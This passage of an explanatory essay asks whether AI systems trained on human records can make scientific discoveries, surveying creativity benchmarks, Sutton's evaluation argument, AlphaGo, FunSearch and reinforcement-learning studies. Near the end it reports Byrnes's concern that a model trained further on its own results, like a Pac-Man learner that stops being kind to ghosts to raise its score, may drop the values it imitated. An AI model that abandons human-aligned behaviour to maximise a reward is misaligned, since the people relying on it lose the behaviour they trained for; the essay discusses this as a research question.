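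A project can also be worth attempting when it will probably fail. Suppose a machine gave powered flight a 1% chance, a programme of gliders cost $1,000, and people valued success at $1 million. The expected benefit would be $10,000, ten times the cost. A machine that had learned what people want would therefore build the gliders even though it predicted failure, whereas one that imitated the most common answer would not.

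Like the Wrights, the inventors of perpetual motion machines also held beliefs that went beyond their evidence. But the Wrights could test and correct their beliefs with gliders and a wind tunnel. Felin and Holweg can fairly reply that somebody had to think of those experiments. Still, the Wrights' case gives more reason to doubt a system that cannot run experiments than to doubt one that has learned from people.

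A related objection concerns how a machine would choose what to combine. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, describe the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley's view that ambitious goals are deceptive, because the steps that lead to them often look unrelated to the goal. Their example is YouTube, which began as a video dating site. The bicycle is similar, since the people who improved it were not trying to fly. A search that started in 1800 and kept only what looked closer to an aeroplane would have discarded it. But the Wrights had a fixed goal and could still use the bicycle, because it already existed by 1900. A machine that learns from human practice likewise starts with what people made for other reasons.

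### Discoveries that need a new concept

Some researchers think the largest discoveries are different in kind from recombination. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three forms of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when a doctor who knows that a drug kills a microbe predicts that it will help an infected patient. Induction derives a rule from many cases. Abduction proposes an explanation for something puzzling, such as the guess that invisible organisms, rather than bad air, cause epidemics.

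Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses general relativity as his test case. Einstein had too little data to arrive at the theory by induction, and he could not have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. So he must have made a jump. Zahavy argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a jump, although a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly work out the consequences. As a remedy, he proposes training systems on physically consistent simulations of the world. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) uses the example of Max Planck, who in 1900 met a failure classical physics could not explain, to ask whether some discoveries require a change in the space of possible explanations.

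The history shows that new premises need a source, but it doesn't show that a language model cannot guess one. Levin's universal search, which runs every possible program, would eventually print Einstein's equations. Einstein also used existing ideas. He took his geometry from nineteenth-century mathematicians, and people had known since Galileo that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, but it was difficult to see that these ideas belonged together.

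A test on simulated planets gives Zahavy more direct support. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes how the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an AI model data from several simulated planetary systems to see whether it would find the law of gravitation. All the systems obeyed Newton's laws. The model found patterns in the data but missed the single rule behind them, and instead produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

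A model may also fail to recognise a conceptual change that somebody else has made. Einstein's theory of special relativity shared much of its mathematics with an earlier theory by Hendrik Lorentz, but Lorentz kept the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) showed a 20-billion-parameter language model pairs of rival explanations like these, from three historical episodes and two invented ones, and asked which was the reinterpretation. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when the descriptions used real names. When neutral labels replaced every name, it was right 48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It still recognised relativity every time, because the formula is distinctive whatever its symbols are called.

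Meaningful names seem to help the model in some way besides memory, as they would help a person. Its accuracy also fell on the invented episodes, from 83% to 25%, and it cannot have read histories of those. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the model had only remembered the history and could not make the judgement. With only five episodes and one fairly small model, the result is suggestive at most.

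In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that the ability LLMs lack belongs to communities rather than individual minds. He discusses BACON, a 1980s program that supporters credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide what counted as data and what was noise. Collins thinks scientists settle such questions as a community. A language also belongs to the group that speaks it, and specialists develop new terms together when they meet something unforeseen. A language model reproduces how a group already talks, but it is not a member and takes no part in changing the language.

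*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese that applied old language to new things. Asked about the internet, it replied in flawless classical prose about manufacturing quotas, in the style of Qing dynasty officials, and it explained Bitcoin through the rules for ritual jade. A Qing official who met those words without explanation might have done no better, so the example shows the limits of old vocabulary more than a difference between machines and people.

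Collins accepts that computers can make new discoveries in what he calls closed spaces, where people already agree on the entities and relationships involved. His examples include chess, Go and protein folding, and he calls molecular biology "hypernormal" science for the same reason. By his classification, a machine may be able to find a cure that depends on molecular biology. His objection would apply if curing the disease required biologists to agree on a new kind of entity. Even then, it is unclear why a system that worked with biologists every day, reading their results and arguing over terms, would have to remain outside their community.

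The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues stress contact with the physical world more than membership of a group. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) treat language models as a technology for passing on what people know, like writing or libraries, and contrast this with how children find out new things. In their tool experiment, participants had to draw a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler (which people associate with compasses), a teapot (which has a round base to trace) or a stove (which is no use). Children and adults usually picked the teapot. Language models were good at identifying which objects go together, but worse than people at picking the unusual object that would work.

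The experiment separates invention from association because the associated object is the wrong answer. But the invention it requires is small, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. More recent tests of the same general ability have had different results.

### How well models combine ideas

Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, compared 35 language models with 75 people on a set of tasks called Kombine. MeteoWeb reports that the sixth version of the preprint appeared in October, and it includes models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The tasks cover what Boden called combinational creativity. Each one supplies two things with no known relationship, such as a blue whale and a mattress, and asks for one of three kinds of connection:

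- An association is a chain of true statements that leads from one thing to the other. Claude Opus 5 got from radio to the Milky Way through a hit song about Vincent van Gogh, who painted *The Starry Night*.
- An analogy finds the same relationships in both things and uses them to invent something. A mattress has a cover that hosts dust mites, and a whale has skin that hosts barnacles. A vacuum cleaner removes the mites, so Claude Fable 5 proposed a drone that grooms whales.
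- A blend finds an abstract description that fits both things and builds a new concept on it. From Adam Smith and bacteria, Claude Opus 4.5 made a "market colony" that coordinates itself through local signals.

Answers also earned points for surprise and originality, but only if the connection was valid.

| Task | Valid answers from models | Valid answers from people |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
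| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blend | 43.4% | 12.8% |

Averaged across the three tasks, people scored below every model, mainly because they rarely found a valid connection. The comparison probably overstates the models' advantage. The participants were members of the public recruited online, not scientists or artists, and skipped questions scored zero. Language models also judged the answers. When all three judges on the panel for analogies and blends agreed, people agreed with them 75% of the time. Errors in the other 25% of cases could explain part of the models' lead, but the lead is so large that the errors would have to favour the models heavily to explain all of it.

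Blends were hardest for both groups. Models usually failed at the abstract description of what the two things share, which is the step that Zahavy and Collins consider most important. For photosynthesis and bread, one model proposed a porous carbohydrate structure whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which is true of bread but not of plants. But for every pair in the test, at least one model found a valid description, and once a model had one, it produced a coherent invention 97.1% of the time.

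Skill at these games does not necessarily carry over to research. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found that models with higher general ability tend to score higher on Kombine, with a correlation of 0.61. The correlation was only 0.18 for a test of scientific ideas, in which a model gets one keyword and must propose a research project.

### When every model has the same idea

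The 35 models invented 2,070 concepts. About one in five (412) shared at least two properties with a concept that another model had invented from the same starting pair. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 invented "testimony opera" from opera and documentary film, and Gemini 3.7 Flash invented "docu-opera" from the same pair. Both concepts mixed archive footage with melodies taken from recorded speech. Overlap was much more common for blends (37.3%) than for analogies (2.6%). Models from the same company overlapped more than twice as often as models from different companies.

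Schapiro and colleagues measured this overlap only among models, so the figures do not show that people would repeat each other less. They did find that people more often used everyday objects and feelings, while models named famous people and places. A group of people and models might therefore draw on a wider range of material than either alone, though the study did not test one.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, they mostly wrote that time is a river or a weaver. This agrees with Wenger and Kenett's finding that models' creative answers are more alike than people's.

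When there are too many combinations to test, laboratories that make the same choices test fewer of them in total. Suppose ten laboratories each choose 1% of the 499,500 pairs. Together they will cover about 9.6% of the pairs if they choose independently and at random, but only 1% if they all use the same list from one model. The single list is still better if the model chooses well enough, but no laboratory will test a useful pair that the list leaves out.

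Models can also narrow research by discouraging people from pursuing new questions. In an example from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), a researcher asks whether anyone has studied how well a language model can predict what personal information someone will share, given a few of that person's past decisions. GPT-6 Sol replies that the question has been studied "substantially". When asked separately to judge the same evidence, it answers that nobody has studied the question and puts the probability of an earlier study at 30%.

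Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, trace the lack of variety to ordinary training, which makes a system more likely to repeat whatever succeeded before. This helps in arithmetic, but in creative work a repeated success is no longer new. They call this the creative paradox, and it applies even when the examples are the system's own best ideas.

One solution is to train one model to advise another. The first model reads a request and writes a short text, called a primer, that suggests how to approach it. The second model, which stays fixed during training, reads the request and the primer and then answers. The first model is rewarded when the answers are good, differ from each other and differ from what the second model would normally say. Training therefore reinforces useful advice without making any particular answer more likely.

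For each request in their test, they generated 64 answers and counted those that were new, good and distinct from one another. The primers led to an average of 22.8 such answers, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the answering model directly. Training that model on more examples did not close the gap and sometimes made the results worse, as the paradox predicts. The primers also worked with larger commercial models that had not been used in the training, which then gave at least four times as many distinct answers.

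The experiment weakens the sceptic's premise that a system can only reproduce what it learned from, because the primer model learned from scored attempts how to steer another model away from its usual behaviour. But "new" here means new to the system. Albalak and colleagues chose this definition because verifying that an answer is new to the world is nearly impossible, except on problems such as open conjectures in mathematics. They also ask where the cured diseases are after billions of dollars of spending on AI.

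### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Researchers can test whether an AI can go beyond what it learned from people by training it only on old text and checking whether it makes discoveries that people made later. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915.

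Nobody has reported a success. 张 describes an attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, who trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla told it about observations that led to modern physics, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation of that effect. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its answers failed. It generally imitated the style of old texts without relating the phenomena to each other.

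Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a larger, 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether it can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but have not reported a result. They did test it on programming, which did not exist in 1930. They showed it a few example Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a few, all with one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the example encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

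That is a very small step, but nobody in its training data had ever written a computer program. Performance also improved slowly with more computing power.

These models are poor stand-ins for a scientist of their day. Talkie learned from 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and its makers planned to train a model at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, next. Much of its text came from faulty machine transcriptions of printed pages. In controlled experiments, a model trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people. If a model like this fails to discover relativity, that is weak evidence that a better model would fail.

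If a model trained on old texts reproduced a later discovery, the result would be hard to trust because newer text might have leaked into its training data. Old books carry modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries get dates wrong. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, both of which came after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff is a sign that later text got in. Even a brief leaked summary of a discovery could spoil the test.

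With a more recent cutoff, researchers can avoid badly transcribed text and use stronger models. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained two language models on the November 2024 version of a materials database, then tested them on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. The models' original training had ended by August 2024. Each test question gave the chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure that did not reveal the composition. The model had to produce the exact formula.

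The researchers suspected that the training data that matter most for discoveries are facts seen only once. By the same reasoning, if 20 of the first 100 birds seen in a forest belong to species seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species not seen before. A model trained on many one-off facts should likewise give more probability to things it has not seen, and any discovery has to be among those.

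Not everything unseen is worth considering. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore define a frontier of plausible statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β. If μ is the share of one-off facts in the training data and ρ is the share of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier, then, for a large data set and a model with well-calibrated probabilities,

α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ probability of a discovery ≤ βμ

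With α at 0.1, β at 0.5, ρ at 0.5 and μ at 20%, the model would make a discovery between 1% and 10% of the time.

In the experiments, the models recovered more of the later materials as the share of one-off examples rose from zero to 100%. Here, an example counted as one-off if no other example contained the same set of elements. The same pattern appeared when models had to predict which single change to a stretch of DNA would produce a given level of gene activity. Variety alone did not explain the pattern, because discoveries still increased when every training set contained the same number of different element sets. The pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, which made the models' probabilities less accurate. Training only on DNA helped little with materials.

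So a model trained on human records can give correct answers that are not in those records, and rare items in the records make this more likely. The discoveries are modest, though, because people had already chosen the elements and properties and described the structure, which left far less to find than in a search for a cure. A formula can also enter a database some time after chemists publish it, so a few of the answers may have been in the models' earlier training data. One stage of training used explanations written by Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model whose own training data could have included the newer materials, but the pattern appeared before that stage.

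Under the same theory, these discoveries come with falsehoods. If a fraction γ of a model's statements on the frontier are true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. If half are true, that is one discovery per falsehood, and if a tenth are true, it is one for every nine. When the researchers tested a model on unseen materials from the 2024 database, a larger share of one-off facts increased both its discoveries and its false answers. If a tenth of a model's proposed cures worked, it would give the hospital nine plausible treatments that do not work for each one that does, with nothing in the record to tell them apart.

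## What must be added to imitation before a system can discover things?

A model that proposes one working cure among many false ones does not yet help the hospital, because it cannot tell which one works. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks the ability to make this judgement separates discovery from imitation. He argued this in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a talk he recorded in 2026 for a meeting on AI in science and mathematics.

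### Variation, evaluation and retention

Sutton describes discovery as needing variation to produce different candidates, evaluation to show how good each one is, and selective retention to keep the good ones to build on. Evolution and experimental science both work this way. Sutton credits the idea to earlier writers, including Donald Campbell and Daniel Dennett, and applies it to modern AI.

A model that has learned only from examples produces variation, because it chooses its words partly at random. But Sutton says it has no way to evaluate what it produces, so it cannot select anything to keep. He also makes the stronger claim that none of its output is both new and good, because whatever is new comes from chance and whatever is good comes from the training data.

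The stronger claim goes too far. What a model has learned sets the odds of each random choice, so an output can depend on both learning and chance. For instance, Uzunoglu and colleagues' models gave some correct formulas for materials that were not in their training data. But the models could not distinguish these formulas from the false ones they gave, which supports what Sutton says about evaluation.

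Sutton exempts several systems from his criticism, including the game players AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the simulated racing driver GT Sophy, the theorem prover AlphaProof, the protein model AlphaFold, and Claude Code, which writes and runs programs. Most of them have an evaluator, such as the result of a game or a test that a program must pass.

AlphaFold doesn't fit the list well. It learned mainly by supervised learning on protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and it doesn't check its prediction for a new protein against the real structure. If its predictions are new and good, learning from examples can sometimes produce such results, at least when the examples record nature rather than human behaviour.

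A person can also supply the evaluation. When someone asks a model for twenty pictures and keeps the best, the person and the model together have made a small discovery by Sutton's definition. To discover things without help, he says, a machine needs an explicit goal for judging its own attempts.

Many current language models already have some way to evaluate their work. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now the dominant way to build models that reason. In this method, an automatic check scores the model's output, for example by testing whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Models can also evaluate their work while they are in use. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe programming agents that test their code, fix what fails and return the program only when it meets every requirement.

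Sutton accepts that engineers have extended some language models beyond imitation, and says his criticism applies to a model only to the extent that it still relies on imitation. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* interprets the talk the same way, and says it is an open question how far such extensions can work outside games, programming and other clearly testable tasks.

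So Sutton's argument supports the sceptic only if the machine does nothing but imitate. Once engineers add an evaluator, the system no longer learns only from human practice, because the evaluator's results are not in the record of that practice. In mathematics, the axioms already determine those results, so the checker mainly keeps the model from relying on its own errors, whereas a medical trial can reveal a fact that nobody knew.

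### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, started with imitation. A neural network learned to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players. The program then played against versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made winning moves more likely. A second network learned from these games to estimate who would win from any position. During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, using the imitation network to decide which moves to consider and the second network to help evaluate the resulting positions.

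In March 2016, experts first took AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol for a mistake. AlphaGo's imitation network estimated that a human player had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that move, so a program that only copied people would almost never have played it. AlphaGo played it because its search found that it led to better positions than the usual moves.

Human games remained useful for suggesting moves. AlphaGo played worse when its designers replaced the imitation network in the search with the stronger network from self-play. They thought this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. In Sutton's terms, imitation was better for variation and self-play was better for evaluation.

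AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, used no human games. It was given only the rules and started by playing random moves. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In these games, a machine could play better than any human without studying human games.

The rules of a game make this possible because they allow a computer to simulate the result of any move exactly and they determine who has won. A hospital has no exact simulation of a patient, and each real trial takes months. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Sutton called this the big gap in the field and said there were no cases of a machine learning a model of its world and then planning with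 it.

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learned its own model of each game and planned with it, so that claim is too broad. Javed made the narrower claim that no system learns a model and plans with it using abstractions it has discovered for itself. Medicine would need a system that can do something like this, because nobody can plan a course of treatment by predicting every molecule in the body.

Formal mathematics is closer to Go, because a program can check every step. AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's method, started with human proofs but learned mostly from what came later. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that after learning briefly from the human proofs, it generated more than 100 million further proof steps by itself.

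### Searching with a language model

A language model can also supply the variation while another program does the evaluating. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, works in a loop:

1. People write a scoring program and a simple first solution, also in the form of a program.
2. The language model reads a few of the best programs so far and writes a new one.
3. A computer runs the new program and scores the result.
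4. Good programs go into a database, from which the next prompts come.

The language model does not change. FunSearch stores the improvements in the database, which it divides into separate groups so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach.

One of its results concerns a problem that resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. Mathematicians want to know how many cards can lie on the table without any three forming a set. In the version with eight features, there are 3^8 = 6,561 possible cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496. FunSearch wrote a program that built one with 512.

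The problem suits this method because checking a collection is much easier than finding one. Any two cards have exactly one third card that completes a set, so a computer can verify the collection by checking 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. Trying every possible collection of 512 cards would take far too long.

AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, applies the same approach to longer programs. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are tables of numbers with four rows and four columns. The method taught in schools needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a shortcut that needs 49 when used twice. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, and Google DeepMind presented it as the first improvement on Strassen's in 56 years for this setting.

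Other people soon pointed out that in 1970 Abraham Waksman had published a method that uses only 46 multiplications. Waksman's method works only if a × b equals b × a for the entries in the matrix. That is true of numbers but not of matrices, so nobody can use it on a large matrix by treating blocks of numbers as single entries. AlphaEvolve's method does work on blocks. For a matrix with 1,024 rows, which takes five levels of blocks, it needs about 90% as many multiplications as Strassen's method (48/49 to the fifth power). The claim of an improvement therefore holds only for methods that work on blocks. Researchers then found a version with 48 multiplications that avoids complex numbers.

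In both systems, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring program. The language model's guesses were much better than random edits because it had learned from human code. Sutton considers this kind of variation, partly informed and partly blind, normal in science.

Adding an evaluator does not guarantee large discoveries. *Beyond hill climbing* (Air Street Press, 2026) summarises a talk on the limits of AI research agents by Roberta Raileanu, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind. These agents can propose a hypothesis, run an experiment, read the result and try again, and the best already make small improvements to the state of the art. But they do not reliably make conceptual leaps, and on long projects they stop making progress where human researchers continue. An evaluator can select only from the ideas it receives, and if it rewards every small gain, it may lead the search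 away from ideas that look worse at first.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses evaluation to change the language model itself. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. The chance that it fails k times in a row is 0.999^k, so

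P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − 0.999^k

If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who reads only the first answer would conclude that the model cannot solve the problem, but someone with an automatic checker could run it 1,000 times and would probably get a solution. If training then raises the success rate to one in two, the model seems to have gained a new ability to the person who reads one answer, while the person with the checker sees a large saving in computer time.

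In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after reinforcement learning. They counted how many problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning each model solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before the training than after it.

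They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more likely to write solutions they could already write, and had made some rare solutions disappear. But training on a stronger model's reasoning did add new solutions.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may also get the answer right by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time. In one set, the model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one sound argument for 24 of them. A harder set had too few problems to be informative. The programming results are better evidence against guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

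The usual training method partly explains the pattern. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, point out that the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the method scores each attempt relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The successful attempt then gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26, so training strongly favours the success. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, all 16 attempts fail in 98.4% of groups.

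Training works best on problems of intermediate difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which training was most effective at the model's "edge of competence", where problems are neither already solved nor impossible.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making existing skills more reliable can create a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training on single steps raises the 30% to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time (0.7^5), without having practised any five-step problems.

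The test used invented systems of algebra, so that no model could have memorised the answers. The models first trained only on single operations, then tried problems that required two to five operations. Their success rates on the longer problems correlated at 0.69 to 0.96 with the product of their success rates on the individual steps. Training the models to maximise their average score also made them worse at some problems, including a few single steps.

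Wang and colleagues treat a model with a 0.24% success rate as having no ability, because it may well fail 128 times in a row. But such a model would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time. So for five steps, the two sides largely describe the same change in different words.

The difference matters in practice on longer problems. At 30% per step, a model completes 20 steps correctly about once in 29 billion attempts. At 70%, it does so about once in 1,250. The original model already had the solution only in the sense that universal search, which runs every possible program, already has it. Both could produce it eventually, but the wait would be too long to be useful. Improving accuracy per step might therefore make it possible to find a cure that needs 20 correct deductions in a row, provided that people could check each step.

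Cai and colleagues tried to directly extend the range of problems that models can solve. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and picked out 20 that it solved very rarely or never. They trained the model on reasoning that a teacher wrote out for these problems, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated the process three times with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On three sets of mathematics problems, the share that the models solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

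That is good evidence that a little outside help can get training started again. But the help came from a teacher who could explain how to approach the problem, and no such teacher exists for a disease that nobody can cure. Cai and colleagues also cite other work in which reinforcement learning without a teacher extended the range when it ran longer under careful control. Yue and colleagues thought that more training and interaction with an environment might change their result, so it does not establish a permanent limit on the method.

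### When no program can check the answer

Most research has no quick, decisive test like the result of a Go game. A hospital can eventually find out whether a drug works, but it cannot run trials of a million ideas, and a historian's interpretation may never have a decisive test. A fast way to predict which ideas are worth pursuing would help. One way to build such a predictor is to train a reward model on people's judgements of research, such as referees' scores or citation counts.

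Even an unreliable judge could be useful. Suppose one research proposal in 1,000 would succeed, and the judge recommends 90% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones. From 100,000 proposals, it would recommend 90 good ones and 9,990 bad ones. A laboratory that tested only the recommended proposals would need about 112 experiments for each success, instead of 1,000.

The judge could also learn the mistakes of the people who trained it. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A reward model trained on their reviews from 1930 would have given low scores to proposals that assumed the continents move. If the judge in the example recommended only 1% of the good proposals because the rest went against current taste, it would find one good proposal among 9,991 recommendations, about a tenth as many as the laboratory would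 find by choosing the same number at random.

Some systems already use a language model to judge what is interesting. Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* describes two that Jeff Clune's laboratory built in 2024. Intelligent Go-Explore explores text games and keeps an archive of promising situations. GPT-4 chooses which ones to return to and which new ones are interesting enough to save. In a coin-collecting maze game, the system won 22 times out of 25, while four simpler methods never won. The other system, OMNI-EPIC, invents tasks for simulated robots and uses a language model to reject the dull ones, a filter that Schmidhuber's *POWERPLAY* lacked. OMNI-EPIC produced more than 200 tasks, including one in which a robot clears dishes from tables in a crowded restaurant.

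Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, objected that these systems are not truly open-ended, because their language models were trained on human data and no longer change. Clune suggested that a growing library of "stepping stones" might eventually lead to ideas that don't derive from human thinking. This could happen only if the judge kept accepting ideas as they became stranger, but a judge trained on human text may be least reliable on the strangest ideas.

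Another solution is to train the judge on results instead of opinions. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies this to AI research, where testing one proposal can require training a model. The judge predicts how much each proposal would improve performance, and its predictions serve as rewards for the system that writes the proposals. The researchers occasionally run some of the experiments and use the results to correct the judge.

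A predictor that scores proposals by whether similar ones have worked reduces the influence of past taste, because a proposal that referees would have disliked can still score well. But if people test only what the predictor recommends, they will never find out about the good proposals it wrongly rejects. Testing a few rejected proposals at random would reveal such mistakes, though many of those experiments would fail.

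There is some evidence that training with a learned reward model can improve more than conversation. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models with either automatic checks or a reward model, keeping the amount of training the same. Training with a reward model on open-ended requests made the models much better at conversation, reasoning and programming. Training with automatic checks improved reasoning, but its gains in conversation levelled off far below those from the reward model. Neither result shows that a reward model can recognise an important new idea.

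Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, would rely more on measurements of the world. The Decoder reports that they imagine agents learning from signals such as a person's resting heart rate or a student's test results. They would still use people's opinions, but only about consequences those people had experienced, as when someone judges a cake by tasting it rather than by reading the recipe. For the incurable patient, this means the final test of a treatment should be whether the patient recovers. A learned evaluator could help choose which treatments to try first, but it could not replace trying them.

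### Learning from its own discoveries

Suppose a machine discovers on Monday that a certain protein drives the patient's disease. It has to remember and use that finding to look for a drug on Tuesday. But a language model's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed once people start using it. Sutton's abstract for his talk *The future of AI* predicts that systems that learn from experience will be much more powerful because they can keep acquiring new knowledge.

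Sequoia Capital's interviewers objected that chatbots already remember things about their users and learn from the context they are given. Javed replied that this context changes what a model does next, but the model itself does not learn. He contrasted this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they relearn by watching their feet, changing a skill that had worked for decades. He accepted that the code editor Cursor updates some of its models with data from many users, but he considered this an inefficient kind of continual learning because one user cannot teach a private copy of the model something specific.

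Updating a model from a single new example tends to damage what it already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says this is "totally curable" and proposes two changes. First, each weight gets its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change with each new example. Second, because ordinary training uses randomness only at the start and the network gradually loses its ability to learn, the system keeps adding new units with random weights. His group has published an algorithm for the second change. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop the full method. They expect it to require training models from scratch, so its success with large models is still a prediction.

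A system can also retain discoveries without changing its weights, by writing them down and reading them later. FunSearch stores programs in a database, much as people store findings in libraries. This works well for a fact about a protein, but less well for a skill that is hard to put into words or a research programme with more findings than the model can read at once.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that an imitator could acquire the process of learning itself. In a test he proposed, engineers would train AlphaZero at chess until it reached a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, saving many versions along the way. They would then train a language model on the whole history of AlphaZero's improvement. With its weights fixed and no practice games, the language model would have to continue the improvement to 3500, a level at which it would score about 99.7% against the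 2500 version. Byrnes is confident that it would fail. He thinks people come to understand a new subject over months and years through the same kind of process, so copying what they write would not reproduce it.

His critics reply that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person would learn too. One of them described how a language model might learn Go. It could write out a position, imagine several continuations, judge where each leads and record a better estimate for the original position. If the model did this over many games and trained itself on the improved estimates, the process would amount to AlphaZero's method written as text.

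A model may also learn more from human records than from AlphaZero's saved versions. A series of chess positions shows that play improved but not why, whereas scientists write down their reasons, failed experiments and changes of mind. A model could learn from such records how to conduct an investigation, even if it needed a notebook to carry one out. No one appears to have run Byrnes's test, so the dispute rests mostly on intuitions about how much a fixed network can work out while it runs.

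Byrnes says that a model that changes its weights by the proposed method is no longer a pure imitator, though he does not object to the method itself. He concludes that Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are very probably safe need not hold for a model that has kept learning from its own results. His example is a machine that learns Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts. If it then trains to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

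## What have AI systems discovered so far?

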